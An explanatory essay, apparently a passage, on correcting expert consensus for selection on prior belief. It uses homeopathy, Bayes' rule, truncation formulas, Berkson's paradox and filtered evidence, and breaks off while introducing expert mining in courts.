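# Correcting expert opinion for selection on prior belief

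## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

People often enter a speciality because they already believe what it tends to conclude. Homeopaths, for example, prescribe remedies so dilute that they may not contain a single molecule of the original substance. Nearly all homeopaths believe that homeopathy works, but few people outside the profession treat this as strong evidence that it does. Someone who thought the remedies were plain water would be unlikely to train to prescribe them, so the profession would be full of believers whether or not the remedies worked. The same problem arises wherever the experts on a question chose their field, including in forecasting advanced AI, which critics suspect of attracting optimists.

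Outsiders can judge whether homeopathy works without counting how many homeopaths believe in it. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) reviewed the research and found no good-quality study of adequate size in which homeopathy beat a placebo or matched another treatment. In its position statement *Homeopathy* (2025), Australia's college of general practitioners (RACGP) tells doctors not to practise homeopathy. Judging a field is harder when no such trials exist and outsiders have to rely mostly on specialists' opinion.

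Physicists choose their field too, but their agreement counts for more, partly because of their record. The physicist Sean Carroll, on his blog Preposterous Universe, attributes the public's greater trust in natural scientists than in social scientists to the number of reliable and non-obvious things natural scientists have worked out. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophical paper on choosing between rival authorities, points out that laypeople can sometimes check such a record for themselves. For example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

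The rest of the reason is that the filter acts on views people hold before they enter a field. Hardly anyone arrives at university with a firm view on quantum mechanics, so physics departments can't have filled up with people who already held the accepted one. A student of homeopathy usually arrives with a view on whether homeopathy works, which is the question outsiders want answered. Physicists are less reliable on whether governments should spend more on particle accelerators than on quantum mechanics, because people who think physics is worth a great deal are more likely to become physicists.

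### Selection, and other reasons why specialists agree

*Selection on prior belief* is a filter that makes people more likely to enter a group if they already hold a certain view. An *entrant* is someone who has passed the filter and now counts as a specialist. Entrants may hold the view because of their temperament or upbringing, or because of good evidence they saw early on. The filter admits both kinds, but entrants drawn in by good evidence deserve more trust.

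Specialists may also agree because they learned something after entry. In *Classifying knowledge used in complementary medicine consultations*, a review of what practitioners rely on, one homeopath says, "I don't understand how it can work, but I've *seen* it work". She counts this as learning, although patients who got better on their own would have given her the same impression. Study can also make people more skeptical. In *Pharmacist Knowledge and Perceptions of Homeopathy*, a survey of recent pharmacy graduates, those who had taken an elective course covering homeopathy were significantly more likely than those who had not to attribute most of its benefits to the placebo effect. Because they studied the subject without setting out to become homeopaths, they are better evidence than homeopaths of how study affects opinion, though still imperfect evidence because they too chose the course.

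Colleagues are another source of agreement. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman also observes that certifying bodies pass trainees who accept what the certifiers regard as the discipline's basic facts, so a diploma is partly a sign of agreement with the people who award it.

Some specialists also have a financial interest in the view they hold. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The funding may have biased the conclusions. Companies may also have chosen to sponsor studies of drugs they expected to do well, which would be another case of selection, this time of studies.

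It helps to know when the belief formed. Suppose a college asked its students on their first day whether the treatment works, and asked them again ten years later. If 95% said yes both times (the numbers are invented), selection is enough to explain the agreement. If the figure rose from 50% to 95%, the cause came after entry, and one would have to find out whether it was evidence, colleagues, salaries or doubters leaving. The cause matters because learning ties specialists' opinions to the facts, which pay, peer pressure and selection don't necessarily do.

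### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

Saying how much a specialist's belief is worth takes a little probability theory. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds after a new observation. In the form that University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, it reads:

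posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test in a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4 that a patient who tests positive is sick, a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick, or about 43%.

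A specialist's belief is evidence for a claim to the extent that the specialist would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that 99% of homeopaths would believe in homeopathy if it worked and 97% would believe in it if it did not (both figures invented). One homeopath's belief then has a likelihood ratio of 99/97, or about 1.02, and should raise a 5% prior probability that homeopathy works to only 5.1%. In a field whose specialists are not selected for already believing a claim, a specialist might accept it with 90% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false (also invented). The likelihood ratio is then 9, which raises the same 5% to 32%. The homeopath may be just as convinced as the other specialist, but the homeopath's belief is much weaker evidence because it would be almost as likely if homeopathy did not work.

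It is often easier to work with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because combining independent pieces of evidence then means adding terms instead of multiplying a long string of ratios.

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | about 1 to 20 | 4.7% |
| −2 | about 1 to 7.4 | 11.9% |
| −1 | about 1 to 2.7 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +1 | about 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| +2 | about 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
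| +3 | about 20 to 1 | 95.3% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.1 to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability. But equal changes in percentage points can require very different amounts of evidence. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes evidence that shifts the log-odds by 2.3, while going from 50% to 50.9%, also a change of 0.9 percentage points, takes a shift of less than 0.04.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* has an example with several clues. Andrew or Betty will collect you from the airport, and you think each equally likely. You see a blue car, which Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive. It was there before you, which is twice as likely with Betty. It honks, which is four times as likely with Betty. The ratios in favour of Betty are 1/2, 2 and 4. They multiply to 4, so the probability that it is Betty is 80%. In log-odds the sum is −0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 1.39. (Arbital counts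 in powers of two; one of its "bits" is 0.69 here.)

### When witnesses add up

The airport calculation assumes that the clues are independent given who is driving, so Betty is no more likely to be late in the blue car than in the red one. Witnesses have to meet the same condition. If two witnesses meet it and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9. For ten such witnesses, it is 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000.

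Goldman shows what happens when they are not independent. Let X and Y both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio of the pair is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a further factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a slavish follower of X, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y adopts X's opinions 80% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For Y to add something, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, for example because Y looked at separate evidence or tested X's reasons against objections that X had missed. To use invented numbers, if Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the factor is 1.5, and a ratio of 3 for X becomes 4.5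 for the pair.

Goldman concludes that a novice can't decide which experts to believe just by counting how many are on each side. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions are generally worthless and thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even by Goldman's own formula, a follower's agreement counts in at least one case. If a follower picked his leader for a good record, and would have picked someone else had the leader often been wrong, he is more likely to agree with a leader who is right than with one who is wrong.

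Selection causes problems even when the experts have never met. Suppose a thousand such homeopaths each have the invented ratio of 1.02. Multiplying their ratios gives several hundred million to one in favour of homeopathy, which is absurd. The mistake is to treat the 99% and 97% behind the ratio as known. Nobody knows the strength of the filter that precisely, and all thousand homeopaths came through the same one. If it would have produced 99% believers whether or not homeopathy works, each homeopath's ratio is exactly 1. After the first few dozen answers, an outsider knows roughly what share of the profession believes, and further answers add almost no evidence about the remedies. The thousand opinions therefore amount to a single observation, the share of believers, and its weight as evidence depends on how probable such a share would be if homeopathy did not work.

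### Two ways to get it wrong

One error is to treat filtered agreement as if the field had admitted people regardless of their views and they had all then reached the same answer. The opposite error is to ignore the specialists' opinion entirely, which amounts to giving everything they believe a likelihood ratio of 1.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, mostly warns against dismissing experts too readily. He asks anyone who wants to do so, "How are you better?" A person who rejects economists as ideologically biased needs some reason to think that his own ideology distorts his judgement less, and the economists still know more economics. Even if only the experts are biased, they may still be more likely to be right than an intelligent layperson who has read a lot. Lewis notes that drug companies want favourable results, but that these are easier to get for a drug that works.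 He thinks people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of one equally capable other person, though he admits that few epistemologists agree. His question matters even to those who reject that position. Selection also affects the outsiders who dismiss specialists, because people who find a field's central claim absurd mostly go and do something else.

Dismissing a whole field is sometimes right. Schwarcz, in a text from McGill University, calls homeopathy one of the rare disciplines with a fundamental flaw at its base. He relies on facts about homeopathy itself: it is scientifically implausible that water remembers absent molecules, and the discipline has not developed since its founder's day. The fact that believers become homeopaths would not have been enough to justify dismissing the field, since believers presumably also take up treatments that work.

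### Two filters

An outsider usually learns what a profession thinks from a survey of some of its members. Two filters determine whose opinions are included, one into the field and one into the sample of specialists who are asked and who answer. If the field admits people for having either of two traits, the first filter can also create a correlation between those traits that is absent in the wider population, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

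These selection effects multiply the odds of belief. In an invented example, one person in ten believes in a treatment, believers are 50 times as likely as doubters to become practitioners, and believing practitioners are twice as likely as doubting ones to answer a survey. The odds of belief are then 1 to 9 (10%) in the population, 50 to 9 (85%) in the profession and 100 to 9 (92%) among those who answer.

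Real surveys leave plenty of room for prior belief to filter who enters the sample. *A cross-sectional workforce survey of three traditional and complementary medicine professions*, carried out in Ontario, got answers from 183 homeopaths, 27.7% of those it invited. Sometimes researchers build the filter themselves. In *Perceptions of homeopathy in supportive cancer care among oncologists and general practitioners*, Bagot, Theunissen and Serral (2021), whose affiliations include Laboratoires Boiron, a maker of homeopathic products, surveyed French doctors. To count as a homeopathic GP, a doctor had to have trained in homeopathy and use it for at least half of all prescriptions. A doctor who had trained, lost faith and stopped prescribing it could not qualify. The 97 who took part had a positive view of homeopathy and gave its safety and effectiveness as their main reasons for using it, a result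 the entry rule came close to guaranteeing.

The same survey's comparison group was 100 GPs with no homeopathic training and no likely plans to get any, and 64% of them prescribed homeopathy to cancer patients as supportive care. This is puzzling because Ernst (2013), summarising a review of 13 surveys of GPs, reports that fewer than 10% treated patients with homeopathy. The gap could come from French medical habits, from the narrower question about cancer care, or from which doctors agreed to answer, and the two figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Getting every French GP to reply would show how much the filter into the sample contributed. But it wouldn't remove the filter into the field, because even a survey that reached every homeopath would include only people who chose homeopathy.

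## What filtering does to a group's average opinion

A filter can greatly shift a group's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. In the simplest case, a field admits exactly those people whose belief in its central claim exceeds some threshold. An outsider who looks only at the field sees just the part of the population's range of opinion above that threshold, a restriction statisticians call *truncation*.

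### How far truncation moves the average

Suppose that belief, measured in log-odds, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that only people above a threshold a enter the field. Greene (2010), in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a textbook chapter on samples of this kind, gives the mean belief of those who enter:

entrants' mean = m + s × λ(α), where α = (a − m) ÷ s

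Here α is the threshold, counted in standard deviations from the population mean, and λ(α) is the *inverse Mills ratio*:

λ(α) = φ(α) ÷ (1 − Φ(α))

The numerator φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at the threshold. The denominator is the area under the curve above the threshold, which is the share of the population that enters. The ratio is the number of standard deviations by which the average entrant exceeds the population mean. This average is the integral of z × φ(z) over every z above α, divided by the share who entered. The slope of the curve at z is −z × φ(z), so the integral equals φ(α).

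The rest of this section uses an invented population in which m = −3, s = 1.5 and the top 5% enter. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.103. Dividing by 0.05 gives an inverse Mills ratio of 2.06, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a shift of 3.09. The entrants' mean is therefore about 0.09, a probability of 52%, compared with 4.7% for the population's mean of −3, even though nobody has learned anything. Moving everyone in the population that far by argument would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22.

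The filter can do this even if it admits people who doubt the claim. The threshold in the example is a log-odds of −0.53, so a person who gives the claim a 37% chance gets in, and slightly more than half of the entrants think it is more likely false than true. The entrants are still far more favourable to the claim than the people who didn't enter.

Truncation also narrows the range of opinion among the entrants. By Greene's formula for the variance, their standard deviation is 0.56, compared with 1.5 in the population. An outsider could easily mistake this agreement for the result of shared evidence.

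The table shows how the shift grows as the field becomes more exclusive, with m and s as before.

| Share who enter | Inverse Mills ratio | Entrants' mean log-odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | −1.80 | 14% |
| 20% | 1.40 | −0.90 | 29% |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.37 | 41% |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.05 | 89% |

The ratio rises by only 1.3 standard deviations when a field takes one person in a thousand instead of one in twenty. The spread of opinion before entry matters at least as much, because the shift is proportional to it. With s = 0.5 instead of 1.5, the top 5% would average about 12%. For new students' views on quantum mechanics, s is close to zero, so even a very exclusive physics department can't have selected much on those views.

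One can sometimes estimate a whole population's average from the average of a filtered group. Greene uses a 1987 newspaper report that the typical "upper affluent American" made $142,000 a year, based on a survey of households with incomes of at least $100,000, the top 2%. Assuming that the logarithm of income follows a normal distribution, he finds the only mean and standard deviation that fit those figures. They imply an average income of $25,554 for all American households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. But Greene knew the threshold, the share of households above it and roughly what shape the distribution had. An outsider studying specialists' beliefs usually knows none of these, and can at best guess the share of people who enter the field.

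### When belief only partly decides entry

People enter a field for reasons besides belief, such as money, talent, a good teacher or a parent in the trade. We can model this by giving each person an entry score that combines belief and these other influences, then admitting the top 5%. Belief then affects entry only to the extent that it correlates with the score.

The high-income survey in Greene's example had a filter of this sort too. It also took in people with a net worth of at least $500,000, not counting their homes, whatever they earned. Greene points out that a survey based on wealth alone would still give a misleading average income, since wealthy people tend to earn more. He calls this incidental truncation, and when both quantities are normal the correction to the formula is a single factor:

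entrants' mean = m + ρ × s × λ(α)

where ρ is the correlation between belief and the entry score. (The economist James Heckman built his method for correcting selected samples on this result.) In the running example, entrants average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the entry score. If ρ is 0.3, each of those standard deviations predicts 0.3 of a standard deviation of belief. The shift falls from 3.09 to about 0.93, and the entrants stand at −2.07, a probability of about 11%.

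That is a much smaller effect, though it still multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The weak filter also hardly narrows the spread of opinion. The entrants' standard deviation is 1.44, compared with 1.5 for the population, so they disagree with each other about as much as everyone else does. Lively disagreement within a field therefore doesn't rule out selection, because a moderate filter can shift the whole range of opinion while barely changing its width.

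The correlation, ρ, matters most here and is the hardest number to find out. Someone who says that a field "attracts believers" is claiming only that ρ is above zero. If ρ is 0.1, the entrants would average 6.4%, which is hardly worth correcting for, but if it is 0.6, they would average 24%.

All these figures also depend on opinions in the population following a bell curve. If most people had no opinion and a few were enthusiasts, the enthusiasts could fill a small field entirely, and the formula would understate the shift.

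### Which average?

The 4.7% and 52% above come from averaging log-odds and converting the result to a probability. Averaging the probabilities directly gives a different answer. If one person gives a claim a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, their mean probability is 25.5%, but their mean log-odds is −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 9%. The higher number dominates the mean probability, while the mean log-odds also reflects how confident the other person is.

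The two averages differ in the running example as well. The last column of this table comes from averaging the individual probabilities.

| Group | Mean log-odds | As a probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | −3.00 | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| Entrants, belief alone decides | 0.09 | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone else | −3.16 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Entrants, correlation 0.3 | −2.07 | 11% | 18% |
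| Everyone else | −3.05 | 4.5% | 9.2% |

Either average works if the same one is used for both groups. On that basis, the weaker filter roughly doubles the average. Comparing its 18% with the population's 4.7% mixes the two averages and makes the filter appear to have nearly quadrupled it. Surveys that report the median answer are easier to handle, because the median person, who in this population gives the claim a 4.7% probability, is the same on both scales.

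### Outsiders are filtered too, but less

Selection also lowers the average belief of those who stay out of a field, but by much less than it raises the average of those who enter. When the top 5% leave to become specialists, the mean of the other 95% falls only from −3 to −3.16, or from 4.7% to 4.1%. A defender of the field may argue that outsiders' doubt deserves as much suspicion as insiders' belief, but the effect on outsiders is too small to support this.

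The filter sorts people without changing what any of them believes, so the average over everyone has to stay at −3. The two shifts, each weighted by the size of its group, must cancel:

5% × 3.09 = 95% × 0.16

The smaller group's average therefore moves further, by the ratio of the group sizes, which here is 19 to 1. If the public and the specialists disagree by 3.26 in log-odds and selection explains the whole gap, the shift in the specialists' average accounts for 95% of it. The public's average stays close to what people thought before anyone studied the question, so one can usually treat the opinion of non-specialists as roughly unfiltered, though it may be badly mistaken.

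Three things can upset this, one of which is a large field. If half the population enters, the shifts are equal and the two halves end up at 14% and 1.5%, so selection gives no reason to prefer either half's opinion.

Another problem is a comparison group that is small and itself selected. This is common because the outsiders whose views get recorded are seldom a random sample. Suppose the people who speak against the field come from the most doubtful 5% of the population. Their mean is −6.09, a probability of about 0.2%, which is exactly as far from the population mean as the specialists' mean is. In a debate, the two groups' averages would be 52% and 0.2% even if neither side had any evidence the other lacked. The French survey of GPs had a milder version of this problem because its comparison group excluded doctors who were planning to take a homeopathy course.

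The asymmetry can also fail when the comparison group is another profession. Economists passed through a filter of their own, rather than becoming economists by declining to be homeopaths, and the cancellation rule puts no limit on how far that filter moved their views. Their views on markets are filtered, though their views on homeopathy are probably close to unfiltered.

### Berkson's paradox

Besides moving the average, a filter can change how opinion varies within a field. The best people in a field may be more sceptical of its claims than the rest even if skill does not lead to doubt, though people who notice this pattern often infer that it does. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, explained the same effect in hospital patients.

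Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, examined a belief that inflammation of the gall bladder (cholecystitis) was connected with diabetes. Downey, in *Jumping to Conclusions*, recounts that some doctors at the time were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes. Berkson imagined a population in which 1% had diabetes, 3% had cholecystitis and neither disease made the other more likely. The example was hypothetical, although people often speak of Berkson's hospital data. He compared diabetics in hospital with a control group of patients who had come about their eyesight. Among these patients, he found an association between diabetes and cholecystitis that did not exist in the population. Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014), in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy and a guide to a history*, note that the effect later went by several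 names and caused lively debates.

Downey works through a simplified version with a million people. Someone with only diabetes or only cholecystitis has a 5% chance of being in the hospital sample, someone with both has a 9.75% chance, and someone with neither has a 1% chance. Among the 514 diabetics in the sample, 5.7% have cholecystitis. Among the 11,088 other patients, about 13% do. Diabetes therefore seems to protect against cholecystitis, even though 3% of the population has cholecystitis whether or not they have diabetes. Patients without diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, which is often cholecystitis.

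The same arithmetic applies to specialists. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are able and half are less able, and that half of each group believes the field's central claim (these numbers are also invented). Belief and ability are then independent, and each of the four combinations has 250 people. Suppose also that either belief or ability is enough for someone to enter the field. Believers enter because they care about the subject, and able people enter because the field offers them good jobs. Only the 250 less able doubters stay out.

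Half of the 500 able entrants believe the claim, as do all 250 of the less able entrants, who could get in only by believing it. The able entrants are no more doubtful than the population they came from, but the filter kept out every less able person who doubted the claim. An observer who ranked the entrants by ability would therefore find that doubt rises with ability, and might wrongly conclude that the cleverest people had seen through the claim.

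### The causal graph

Statisticians often draw such cases as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from belief to entry and another from ability to entry, but no arrow connects belief and ability. A common effect like entry is called a *collider* because the arrows meet there. Conditioning on a collider means looking only at people who share the same value of it. This can create a correlation between the causes, known as collider bias. Anyone who surveys a field's members is conditioning on entry.

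*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) repeats an example in which some guests at a party eat tainted sandwiches and some had already caught the flu. Either can cause a fever. Eating the sandwiches is unrelated to having the flu, but among guests with a fever, those who avoided the sandwiches must have had the flu, so eating the sandwiches and having the flu are negatively associated in that group.

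If skill leads to doubt, we need a different diagram, with an arrow from ability to belief. An observer can't tell which of the two diagrams is right by surveying the field's members. Suppose ability did produce doubt, so that only 20% of able people in the population believed the claim. Under the same entry rule, 20% of the able entrants and 100% of the less able ones would believe it. The best people would again be more sceptical, and an observer who didn't know what able people thought before entry couldn't say how much of the difference came from the filter.

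There is still a reason to listen to the able sceptics. If their ability would have got them into the field whatever they believed, their opinions were filtered less than their colleagues' and are a better guide to what people think when they haven't been selected for their beliefs. That is a much weaker reason to listen to them than if they had found a flaw in the field's case.

A strict enough filter can even reverse a real correlation. Downey took the SAT scores of about 1,400 Americans born in the early 1980s, whose mathematical and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.73. He imagined a university that admitted everyone with a total of at least 1320. Among the 95 people who qualified, the correlation was −0.33. With a minimum of 1200, it was close to zero. If students above 1300 went elsewhere, leaving only those between 1200 and 1300, it fell to −0.84. Likewise, if a field admitted people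 on some total of belief and ability, its abler members could be less inclined to believe a claim even if able people in general were more inclined to believe it.

### Entry rules under which the pattern vanishes

It would be too easy to dismiss every able sceptic as an artefact of selection. Whether the artefact arises depends on the entry rule, and Nguyen and colleagues give an exact condition for traits that people either have or lack. Write p for the chance of entry. If the two traits are independent in the population, then among entrants their odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association, is:

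p(both) × p(neither) ÷ [p(belief only) × p(ability only)]

In Downey's hospital this ratio is 0.0975 × 0.01 ÷ (0.05 × 0.05), or 0.39, so the association is negative. If people with both diseases had a 25% chance of being in the sample, the ratio would be 1 and the association would disappear.

The ratio is 1 if only one of the traits affects entry. Kraus made this point in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic and a Disease* in 1954, when doctors were using hospital patients to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. He argued that smoking, unlike gall bladder disease, does not send people to hospital except through the diseases it may cause. In his worked example, 60% of the population smokes, smoking is unrelated to lung cancer, and hospitals admit half of all lung cancer patients but only 0.5% of everyone else. Smokers then make up 60% of both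 the cancer patients in hospital and the controls, so comparing the two groups correctly shows no link. Likewise, a field that selected strongly for belief and not at all for ability would be full of believers, but its most able members would believe as often as the rest.

The ratio is also 1 when each trait multiplies the chance of entry by the same factor whether or not the person has the other. This can happen when people apply to a field because of what they believe and an examination then decides who gets in. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of believers and 2% of doubters apply, and that 50% of able applicants and 5% of the others pass. If the population has 1,000 people with each of the four combinations of belief and ability, the field admits 100 able believers, 10 less able believers, 10 able doubters and 1 less able doubter. Believers make up 91% of both the able and the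 less able members. The filter has raised the average from 50% in the population to 91% in the field without creating a link between ability and doubt. If observers found such a link in a field like this, they would need another explanation, and skill leading to doubt would be a serious candidate.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that when both traits make entry more likely, the traits must be negatively associated either among those who enter or among those who don't. With the examination, a weak negative association appears among those who stayed out.

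The artefact can also run the other way. Suppose a field recruits able believers especially hard, giving them a 20% chance of entry, compared with 2% for people with only one of the two traits and 1% for people with neither. The odds ratio is then 5. With 1,000 people of each kind, 91% of the able entrants believe, compared with 67% of the less able. The field's supporters could then claim that its ablest members are the most likely to believe, with no better justification than the sceptics had earlier.

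The strength of the artefact therefore depends on how the two traits combine to affect selection. In simulations, *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) found that collider bias grew linearly with the gap between the traits' joint effect on selection and the product of their separate effects. On this measure, the share of people selected made no difference. A field that takes one person in a thousand will have a badly shifted average opinion if it selects on belief, but it needn't have a spurious link between ability and doubt.

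The direct way to check whether the filter produced the difference between able and less able specialists is to look outside the field. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes medical students studying whether gout and rheumatoid arthritis are associated, in a hospital where by assumption they aren't. Students who read the charts of all 10,000 patients find no association, but those who read only the rheumatology clinic's charts conclude that gout may protect against rheumatoid arthritis. For a field of specialists, the equivalent of the full set of charts is a survey of able people taken before any of them chose a career. If they already doubted the claim more than others did, the filter does not explain all of the difference.

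## How much evidence a filtered specialist's word carries

To judge whether a field's central claim is true, an outsider needs the likelihood ratio of what he observed. Knowing how far a filter has moved the field's average opinion isn't enough. What he observed is that some process selected this specialist, put her in front of him and led her to say she believes the claim. As with the homeopaths, her belief is no evidence if that process would have produced a believer whether or not the claim was true.

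In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the principle with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The table gives this probability for three invented ways of choosing.

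| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and would have reported them however they landed | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Names every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and a speaker who has seen ten flips names three that landed heads. If he chose which three flips to report before seeing them, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. If he names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so his report is strong evidence that the coin favours tails. If he names three heads whenever he can, his report tells us very little, because he can usually do so with either coin (99.7% of the time if it favours heads and 70% if it favours tails). Likewise, we learn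 very little when a profession that can always find believers puts some forward.

The Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky also uses, works the same way. One of three doors hides a prize. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 and shows an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the prize is twice as likely to be behind door 3 as behind door 1. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

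Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, conclude that a model of a conditional-probability puzzle has to represent how the information was obtained as well as the information itself. One well-known puzzle asks how likely it is that Mr. Smith has two boys, given that one of his two children is a boy. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) points out that the usual answer depends on a tacit assumption about how we learned of the boy. If we asked Mr. Smith whether he had at least one son and he said yes, the probability is one in three. If we met one of his children at random and it was a boy, the probability is one in two, because we were more likely to meet a boy in a family with two of them.

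### Thirty entrants out of a thousand

A field that admits only believers can still provide some evidence through its size. Suppose 1,000 people come across a claim (all figures here are invented). Each independently forms a favourable impression of it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Of those with a favourable impression, 5% enter the field, and nobody else does. An outsider counts 30 entrants, all of whom believe the claim.

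Treating the 30 specialists as independent witnesses would overstate the evidence. A favourable impression has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so 30 independent ones would have a combined ratio of 1.5 to the 30th power, or about 190,000. An outsider who gave the claim a 1% chance beforehand would then be more than 99.9% sure of it.

But the field admitted these 30 people because they had favourable impressions, so the outsider learns nothing from finding that they have them. What could have come out differently is the number of entrants. Each of the 1,000 people had a 3% chance of entering if the claim is true (0.6 × 5%) and a 2% chance if it is false, so we should expect about 30 entrants in one case and 20 in the other. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly 30 in each case. Dividing one by the other, the number of ways of choosing 30 people from 1,000 cancels, which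 leaves:

likelihood ratio = (0.03 ÷ 0.02)^30 × (0.97 ÷ 0.98)^970 ≈ 190,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 9

The first factor is the outsider's original calculation. The second comes from the 970 people who stayed out. Each of them is slight evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.99, but together they cancel nearly all of the apparent evidence from the entrants. The outsider who started at 1% should end up at about 8.5%.

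A ratio of 9 is still respectable evidence. Suppose the outsider had instead asked 30 of the original 1,000 people, chosen at random, about the claim. If the claim is true, the typical result is 18 favourable answers and 12 unfavourable ones, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the 6th power, or about 11. So this small random poll is slightly stronger evidence than a complete count of the specialists. The outsider can also interpret the poll without knowing how many people with favourable impressions enter the field.

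The number of specialists is useless as evidence unless the outsider knows the entry rate. Suppose the outsider thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 7.5%. We would then expect thirty entrants if the claim is true and the rate is 5%, but also if the claim is false and the rate is 7.5%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.95, which is very slight evidence against the claim. The table shows the ratio for other numbers of entrants.

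| Entrants | Likelihood ratio if the entry rate is 5% | If it may equally be 5% or 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 9.2 | 0.95 |
| 35 | 73 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 4,700 | 30 |

Extreme numbers are still informative, because neither entry rate would often produce 45 entrants if the claim were false. But this depends on ruling out higher rates. If 11.25% were also possible, 45 entrants would be unsurprising even if the claim were false.

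Uncertainty about how many people came across the question weakens the evidence just as much. If the outsider knows that the entry rate is 5% but thinks that either 1,000 or 1,500 people were exposed, the ratio for 30 entrants is again about 0.95. In most real fields, nobody knows the entry rate or the number exposed to within a factor of 1.5. For homeopathy, it isn't even clear whether to count everyone who has heard of it, everyone who has tried it, or everyone who has thought about it for an afternoon. Entry rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a new source of grants. The evidence comes from the proportion of exposed people who entered, so an outsider who sees only the entrants has almost none of it.

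The example is extreme because it keeps out every doubter. If some get in, the mix of opinion within the field is also evidence, and an outsider can use it without knowing how many people stayed out. Suppose the field admits people with favourable impressions at five times the rate of everyone else. Believers should then outnumber doubters by 7.5 to 1 if the claim is true and by 3.3 to 1 if it is false, so an outsider who finds 30 believers and 4 doubters has evidence of about 4 to 1 in favour of the claim. But the outsider now has to know how strong the filter is. If the field admitted believers at a little over 11 times the rate of doubters, there would be 7.5 believers for every doubter even if the claim were false.

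### One expert witness out of several

Courts face a small version of this problem. In American federal lawsuits, a party can ask several experts for a report on the same question and then call only the one with the most helpful report. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, calls this "expert mining", by analogy with a researcher who runs many statistical tests and publishes the one that worked. The other side can question an expert who testifies, but under the rules it has almost no access to what the other experts found.

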